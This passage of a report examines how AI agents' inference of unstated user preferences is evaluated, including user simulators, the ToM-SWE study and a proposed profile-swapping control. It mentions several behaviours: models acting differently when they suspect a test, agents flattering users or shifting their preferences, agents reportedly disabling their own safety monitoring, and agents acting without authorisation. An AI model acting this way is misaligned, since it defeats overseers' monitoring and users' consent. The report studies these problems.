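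| Earned deep trust | Also respond well to a feeling the user has shared, without avoiding it or lecturing | Deep vulnerabilities |

The user doesn't have to reveal something just because the gate is open. If the companion judges or lectures, the user drops back one gate and becomes guarded about the subject. A bland reply closes every gate above the second. So from the fourth gate up, a bland reply closes more gates than a lecture does, which seems odd.

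To find out whether the gate mattered, Liu and colleagues trained some simulators without the notes on which gate each item was behind, then used the simulators to rank 12 companion systems. Removing the notes moved systems by up to three places in the ranking, compared with at most one place when the original test was repeated with a different random seed. Removing them caused no detectable change in any system's own score.

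The result is weaker evidence for the gate than it looks. The simulators trained without the notes still held information back, because they had learned to do so from example conversations. At the larger of the two model sizes tested, they did so about as well as the simulator trained with the notes. Model size also affected the ranking. With the notes intact, the larger model's ranking correlated with the published one at 0.993, and the smaller model's at 0.853. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on how testers build the simulator, but it does not show that the three-place shift came from simulators opening the gate too easily.

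It is also unclear how well the gates describe real people. In real conversations, users shared deeper material more often after a gate opened, but the gates didn't predict how much they eventually revealed. Raters asked to pick the real person's message from a pair chose the simulator's 37.8% of the time, so they could often tell the difference.

A similar gate would suit a test of preference inference. The woman booking a table might mention her friend's crutches only if the agent asked about the guests or proposed an upstairs room. But real users volunteer some of what they want, especially if it is important to them, so a gate that always made the agent ask would make the simulated user unrealistically reticent instead of overly helpful.

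### Damaging simulators on purpose

In November 2026, Hengguang Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested methods for evaluating user simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as apps, games and documents. A simulator replayed each session with another agent, using a profile of the original user. The researchers then damaged the simulator in one of ten ways, replayed the session, and checked whether the evaluation methods gave it a lower score.

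They grouped the damage by what it mainly affects, and designed a new evaluation suite with a check at each level:

| Level | What the check asks | Damage to the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of agents | Do simulated users put agents in the same order as real users? | Favours one agent; stays dissatisfied because the original user was |
| Users as a group | Do simulated users make similar requests, give a similar share of the information and react similarly to errors? | Approves broken work; stops early; reveals requirements at the start |
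| Each user | Does the simulated user keep this person's goal, requirements and manner? | Pursues another goal; loses requirements; changes writing style; changes language; helps to fix the agent's code |

Two of the four existing suites detected six kinds of damage, one detected five, and one, adapted from the similarity index on which people score 92.7, detected none. None of the four detected it when a simulator favoured one agent, even though this changed the agents' scores and ranks.

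The new suite detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence of its quality because the same researchers designed both the damage and the suite. A suite was also credited with detecting damage if just one of its measures fell reliably, even by a small amount. When simulators stopped early, for example, the new suite's most sensitive measure for individual sessions ranked the undamaged version higher only 56% of the time, where 50% would be chance. The existing suites' failures to detect damage are more informative, particularly when the damage was as basic as approving broken work.

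The levels can give different answers because a problem that is visible at one level may be hidden at another. If half of a group of simulated users become too strict and half too lenient, the group may look normal even though every individual is wrong. In two replays of the same session, neither deliberately damaged, a user wanted a name, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the image files, while the other only wrote prompts for making them. The simulated user called both packages "perfect", so its ratings can't be used to rank the two agents.

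It isn't always clear what an individual simulated user should have done. Another real user asked for channel ideas and settled on alternate history after the agent suggested it. In the replay, a different agent offered different suggestions, and the simulated user chose internet mysteries. The new suite counted this as a major change of goal, but the real user had no topic in mind at the start and might also have chosen differently from a different list.

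The researchers used their suite to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. Three used the researchers' own profiles with different language models.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Users as a group | Each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | **87** | 83 |
| SimulatorArena method | **57** | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | **84** |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
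| Simulator from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to simulate users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The one that ranked agents best came fourth on fidelity to the behaviour of users as a group and tied for fourth on fidelity to each user.

### Is it enough to rank agents correctly?

Simulated users arguably don't need to be realistic when a benchmark is used to choose between agents. If a simulator inflates every agent's score by ten points, their ranking stays the same.

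There is some evidence for this view. When Dou and colleagues gave simulators detailed profiles of real users, the resulting ratings of assistants correlated with people's ratings at 0.77 for maths tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared simulators on their rankings of ten search systems. Every simulator that considered whether the results were relevant ordered roughly 40 or more of the 45 possible pairs the same way as a standard answer key. The simulators' realism was only moderately related to how well they ranked the systems.

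Both results come from favourable conditions. Dou and colleagues took their profiles from the same conversations they were trying to reproduce, and nobody has such conversations for a new task. Search systems can be scored against an answer key for relevance, but no such key exists for what a particular user wants. In the harder setting of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, guessing would put 18 of 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did. The simulator that ranked agents best got 30 pairs right, and the Claude Sonnet 5 simulator got 26.

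A simulator can also mostly preserve the ranking of systems but distort their scores. When Liu and colleagues used a prompted GPT-5.1 as the user, none of the 12 companion systems moved by more than two places, but every system's score rose by about half a point. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have missed this rise, and anyone who compared the scores with last year's would have concluded that all 12 systems had improved.

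Making a simulator more lifelike doesn't necessarily make its scores more accurate. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) found that giving a simulator a persona could make it behave more like people while moving its success rates further from theirs.

The defence also depends on a simulator's faults helping or hurting every agent about equally, which is especially doubtful in tests of preference inference. Suppose one agent studies a user's past bookings, while another just asks "Anything else?" and does what it is told. With people who often reply "no", the first might book the right table 65% of the time and the second 45%. If a simulator lists all its preferences when asked, those figures might rise to 70% and 85%, reversing the order because the simulator supplies the preferences that the second agent can't work out.

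A developer can't tell from even a correct ranking whether the best agent is good enough to book without asking, because that depends on how often it would be wrong with real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For preference inference, that smaller set should include tasks in which people tend to leave out something they want, because an overly helpful simulator changes the results of those tasks most.

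## Checking preference inference in agents people use

The 451 people who played τ-bench customers worked from scripts, so the researchers knew what each customer wanted. When an agent books a table for a real customer, nobody has written down her unspoken preferences. The company that runs the agent can see that she kept the booking, but it can't tell from that whether she wanted a quiet room, would have been happy anywhere, or disliked the table and didn't bother to change it.

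Test results can't fill this gap. Simulated users differ from real ones, and models often suspect that they are in a test, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This suspicion makes their behaviour in tests a weaker guide to how they will treat real users, but nobody knows how large the effect is. Anthropic linked such suspicions to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated how these suspicions changed the model's behaviour.

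### Evidence from real use

Five kinds of evidence can stand in for the missing record of what a user wanted.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | She didn't object enough to change the result | Whether she would have accepted almost anything, and faults she never noticed |
| Corrections | A particular choice was wrong for her | Mistakes she puts up with or fixes somewhere else |
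| Later reversals, such as returns and cancellations | Regret that took time to appear | Whether her circumstances changed, and choices she can't undo |
| Interviews | Her reasons | Wants she can't put into words, and reasons she makes up when asked |
| Preferences recorded in advance | What she wanted before the agent could influence her | Anything nobody thought to ask about, and changes since then |

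Most users say little about how well an agent did. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 test cases built from sessions in which people gave a Chinese AI assistant negative feedback. Even in these cases, only 11.5% of users complained in words, while 39.7% tried to get the conversation back on track. Factual errors were the main failure in only 6.8% of cases, while wordiness, misread intentions and unfinished tasks made up 63.8%. A company that checked answers only for accuracy would miss nearly all of these last three kinds of failure.

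Corrections and reversals are more specific, but their causes can be unclear. If a user moves her booking from the back room to the terrace, the agent may have misjudged her taste, or the weather may have improved. A developer who deletes a test two weeks after an agent wrote it might never have wanted the test, or might have removed the function it tested.

An interviewer can ask users which explanation is right. For *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), researchers watched people build personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts, then had them privately review what ChatGPT had stored about them in its memory before discussing it. This works well for finding false entries, because people can recognise mistakes about themselves, but they are less likely to notice that something important is missing.

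Preferences recorded in advance are the closest equivalent to a benchmark's ground truth. In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), participants rated their preferences from 1 to 10 before planning activities with several chatbots. That study was about giving people control over a chatbot, but researchers could use the same kind of record to test inference by hiding it from the agent. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants listed sensitive facts they didn't want others to learn, and an agent then took part in a group discussion on their behalf. This kind of wish is easy to score because the agent either reveals the fact or doesn't. A taste in restaurants is harder to score because a user may rate quiet rooms 8 out of 10 and still want a noisy terrace on a warm evening.

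### A second agent that models the developer

Some of the best field evidence comes from programming. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, paired a coding agent with a second agent whose only job is to model the developer. If she asks for a program that collects data from websites, her request may not say which of two popular code libraries she prefers, but her earlier sessions might. The second agent keeps a memory with three levels:

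1. **Sessions:** complete records of her earlier work with the agent.
2. **Session analyses:** for each session, what she was trying to do, how she communicated, and which coding preferences she showed.
3. **Overall profile:** a summary across sessions, for example that she likes short answers, wants all questions at the start, and always writes tests first.

The coding agent decides when to consult the second agent. The second agent starts from the overall profile, can search or read its memory up to three times, and then returns suggestions with a confidence score. After the session, it analyses the session and updates the profile. The coding agent therefore doesn't have to read the developer's whole history while fixing her code.

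To test this, Zhou, Chen and colleagues collected 453 real sessions between developers and coding agents, with the developers' consent, and derived 15 profiles from them. Each profile combines a communication style with preferences drawn from 75 recurring practices, and comes with a history of 20 sessions. They then paired the profiles with 500 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. The agent received only a vague version of each task, while GPT-5 played the developer and had the full description.

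The table shows how many tasks the agents solved when Claude Sonnet 4 did the coding. In the older of the two benchmarks, every simulated developer follows the same instructions, and the agent has no history to learn from.

| Agent | Older benchmark, one kind of user | New benchmark, 15 profiles with histories |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent alone | 51.9% | 18.1% |
| With the second agent | 63.4% | 59.7% |

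These figures come from the results section of *ToM-SWE*. Its introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5% for the new benchmark, a gap of about the same size.

A task counts as solved if the code passes the project's own tests, which check whether the problem is fixed, not whether the code follows the developer's preferences. The second agent probably helped mostly by working out how to get information from the developer. Some of the simulated developers answer only the first of several questions, and refuse to answer any once work has begun. An agent that has learned this from earlier sessions can ask its most important question at the start. Learning how to question a developer is a way of adapting to her, but it has little to do with knowing which library she likes.

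Zhou, Chen and colleagues also tried letting the coding agent search the old sessions itself. With all three models they tested, this did worse than adding the second agent, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the share of solved tasks from 18.7% to 14.4%. They conclude that an agent has to reason about its user's history, not just retrieve it. But the second agent in this comparison was always Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had help from a newer model. That can't be the whole explanation, since the coding agent still solved 38.0% of a sample of 100 tasks when paired with GPT-5 nano, a much cheaper model.

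The second agent also raised the score on the older benchmark by 11.5 percentage points, without any history. Some of the benefit must therefore come from having another model think about the request. The histories were also clearer than real ones, because GPT-5 had rewritten the developers' messages to fit their profiles. *ToM-SWE* does not report a run in which the second agent read the history of the wrong profile. Such a run would have shown how much knowing the particular user mattered, and would have taken little extra work with simulated users.

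### What 86% acceptance supports

Seventeen professional developers then used the system for three weeks on their own work. Over 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions, and the developers marked each one "accept", "almost right, let me modify it" or "reject". They accepted 86.2% of the suggestions (74.1% as they were and 12.1% with changes) and rejected the other 24.

Programmers working on real tasks are much better judges of a suggestion than a simulated user. The 86% shows that they usually found the suggestions good enough to use, but not that the second agent had inferred what a particular developer wanted. Zhou, Chen and colleagues chose to observe ordinary work rather than use a control group, and they don't claim that the system made anyone more productive.

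The quoted suggestions include adding tests for a new function and keeping edits small, which many developers would accept from an agent that knew nothing about them. A third, to restructure the code according to the "Linux development philosophy", sounds more personal. The benchmark's own profiles overlap a lot. *ToM-SWE* lists a sample preference for each of the 15 profiles, but only nine of these preferences are different, including thorough testing and descriptive commit messages (the notes that explain a change to the code).

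Similarly, when people judged workplace messages based on profiles that an AI system had inferred about them, they generally preferred messages that sounded like them. But *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) found that neutral wording was probably sufficient and safer in some situations, such as a last-minute schedule change.

Some evidence suggests that the developers would not have accepted just any sensible suggestion. In a sample of 50 suggestions, successful ones typically had a confidence of 90–95%, while failed ones often had a lower confidence, such as 70%. Zhou, Chen and colleagues say that the second agent made generic suggestions when it was unsure, and that these didn't match what developers expected. But the agent also struggled most with the vaguest requests, so it is hard to tell whether those suggestions failed because they were generic or because nobody could have known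 what the developer meant.

Recall could also explain part of the acceptance rate. One developer liked that the system helped "explicitly write out rules I already have in my previous conversations".

The 86% also leaves out preferences that the system missed. The coding agent chose when to consult the second agent, and sessions averaged less than one suggestion each. If a developer had five unspoken preferences in a session but received only one suggestion and accepted it, the acceptance rate for that session would be 100%.

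### Swapping the profiles

A better study would sometimes base the suggestions on another developer's profile, which would extend the matched-cases test to real users. It could work like this:

1. Each developer uses the agent for a few weeks, so that it can build a profile.
2. From then on, each time the coding agent consults the second agent, the system randomly gives the second agent the developer's own profile, the profile of someone who does similar work, or no profile.
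3. All the suggestions look the same, and neither the developer nor the person analysing the results knows which profile the second agent used.
4. The researchers compare how often the developer accepts each kind.

The following invented results show what the comparison could reveal.

| Own profile | Similar developer's profile | No profile | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 85% | 84% | The suggestions suit most developers |
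| 86% | 84% | 60% | The profile identifies the kind of work, but little about the person |
| 86% | 58% | 60% | The profile captures what this developer wants |

The study would have to be larger than the one with 17 developers. If the true acceptance rates were 86% with a developer's own profile and 80% with someone else's, splitting 174 suggestions evenly between the two kinds of profile would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, almost twice the difference. A study would need roughly 600 suggestions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each developer tends to accept or reject most of what she sees.

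Choosing the other profile at random would make the agent look better than it is. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, demonstrated this with a small language model that sorted news articles into 15 categories, using six earlier articles from the same user. They then replaced the user's history in several ways:

| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
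| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Assembled from other users' articles, matched by category and similar in content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A random swap lowered performance by 10.1 points, mostly because it changed the subject. Giving the model only the categories of the six articles, without their text, reproduced 8.7 of those points, so the drop is weak evidence that the model knew its users well. For users who weren't in the training data, a random swap still lowered performance by 7.9 points, but a user's own history beat a similar user's by only 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

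The same thing could happen with developers. If a web designer received suggestions based on a database engineer's profile, she would reject many of them as irrelevant, and the suggestions from her own profile would look very personal by comparison. The second step above therefore uses the profile of someone who does similar work.

Romanova and colleagues also show that the measured benefit of a profile depends on the baseline. Hiding the history from a model trained to use one lowered its score by 4.8 points, but a model trained to work without any history scored only 2.3 points below the model with history. A fair study of developers would therefore compare the system with an agent built to give good general advice, not with the same agent with its memory removed.

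News categories are very different from what a developer wants, so these results are more useful for designing the study than for predicting its outcome. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses a similar control, replacing a user's records with closely matched records from other people and rejecting cases without a close enough match. People also judge the results without knowing their source, answering separate questions about whether the task was done properly and whether the style fits the user.

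No published field study appears to have swapped profiles among people using an agent for their own work. One of the closest is *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study in which people repeatedly asked a model for relationship advice. The model used its memory of earlier conversations, answers to a survey, or no personal information. Participants found the advice considerably more personalised when the model used memory or survey answers. But no participant received advice based on someone else's information, so the study can't separate the effect of accurate knowledge from the effect of any personal detail.

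A company might reasonably hesitate to run such a study, because a developer's profile could reveal private details of her work to someone else. Building a substitute profile from many consenting developers, as Romanova and colleagues did with articles, would reduce that risk. A bad suggestion would also do limited harm if the developer reviewed it before the agent acted.

### Why satisfaction is a poor criterion

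Users may say that an agent understood them even when it did not. One participant in the *ToM-SWE* study felt that the agent had created an accurate profile, but people tend to see themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), people often rate a description more favourably when they believe it is about them, even if the text is the same. That thesis also found that people considered made-up AI predictions about them more valid when the predictions were positive.

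A profile might also help an agent flatter its user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery and undue agreement in language models, can test this because it gives models the same prompts with a matching user profile, a mismatched one or none. If researchers using the swapped-profile control measured only satisfaction, they could mistake flattery for successful inference. A developer might prefer suggestions based on her own profile because they tell her that her design is excellent. Researchers therefore need another measure too, such as whether the code still works a month later.

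Simulated users can also give failed work high ratings. In the *ToM-SWE* benchmark, they rated the coding agent 2.57 out of 5 on its own and 3.62 with the second agent. The second agent also increased the rate of high ratings for failed tasks, from 8.8% to 21.5%. Zhou, Chen and colleagues consider this a good result because the simulated users were rewarding clear communication and careful investigation. Yet one simulated user praised a "precise fix" on a task the agent had failed to solve, and a real developer might do the same until she ran the program.

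An agent can also please a user by changing what she wants. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) offers a way to detect this. Participants made a set of choices, talked with an AI system that argued for a particular ranking of the options, and then made the choices again. The researchers varied which ranking the system argued for and whether it adapted to the participant's background or style. Asking participants only at the end whether they liked the recommendation would not reveal any change in their views.

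Even when an agent doesn't change a user's preferences, what she likes today may not serve her later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When they later had to extend the game without the agent, they did little better than the chatbot group, despite starting with better code.

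The students who used the agent also reported understanding their code less well, but they still preferred the agent. Even those who had used the chatbot leaned towards an agent for new tasks, rating the agent 3.9 out of 5 and the chatbot 2.7. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run".

The students may still have been right about what they wanted. They were building a small game for course credit, and many people have no reason to understand code they will never use again. Someone who maintains a payroll system probably needs to understand its code, but an agent that considered only satisfaction would learn to do all the work for both. The study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the students would later have regretted their choice. It also used GPT-4.1, an older model.

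### The cost of inferring too much

An acceptance rate that is high enough for an agent that makes suggestions may be far too low for one that acts on its own. In the *ToM-SWE* field study, developers could reject a wrong guess in a few seconds. If the agent had acted without showing them its suggestions, it would have acted on the 24 that they rejected. Suppose that acting on a correct inference saves a minute and undoing a wrong one takes half an hour. In 100 cases, an agent that is right 86% of the time would save 86 minutes, but undoing its mistakes would take seven hours.

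A company could estimate this risk by having the agent check a random sample of its confident inferences. In one case out of 20, say, the agent would record its guess and then ask the user what she wanted before acting. Her answer might depend on the wording of the question, and some users would find being asked annoying. But the checks would also catch mistakes that users would otherwise not notice or report.

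Wrong inferences can accumulate when an agent saves them. For example, a developer might delete a code comment that was out of date, and an analysis of the session might note that she dislikes comments. If this goes into her overall profile, the agent may leave out comments for months, and she may never find out why. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tests for claims that go beyond the evidence. It gives a model a few facts about a user, asks for something like a dating profile or a letter of recommendation, and has an LLM judge compare every claim about the user with those facts. Some prompts invite guessing, such as one that asks the model to describe the user's home. A guess is harmless there if the model presents it as one, but a later session may treat a saved guess as a fact.

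Correct inferences can do harm too, especially when they concern health, religion or money. Suppose an agent sees weekly hospital appointments in a user's calendar and works out that she is seriously ill. It might rightly avoid booking dinner on the evenings after treatment, but explaining why to the other guests would reveal something she may not have told them. She might also object to the agent recording her illness at all, even if every booking suits her. An acceptance rate would miss that objection because it would count all of those bookings as successes.

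Evaluations can encourage this kind of profiling. Hong and colleagues judge how well an assistant suits a user by using profiles that include age, region, education and the price range of the user's device, some of which they infer from conversations. They keep the categories broad to protect privacy, but a judge given only the facts that a user is elderly and lives in a village can reward an assistant for tailoring its answers to a stereotype. An assistant trained on those judgements could learn to look for the same traits.

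An agent can also mistake a guess about what a user wants for permission to act on it. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Similarly, an agent might infer that a traveller who always chooses an aisle seat would probably like one on her next flight, but it would still need her permission to buy the ticket. If it buys one without permission and she is pleased, it will still score well on measures of her acceptance, her satisfaction and even agreement with a preference recorded in advance, so a tester has to check separately whether she authorised the purchase.
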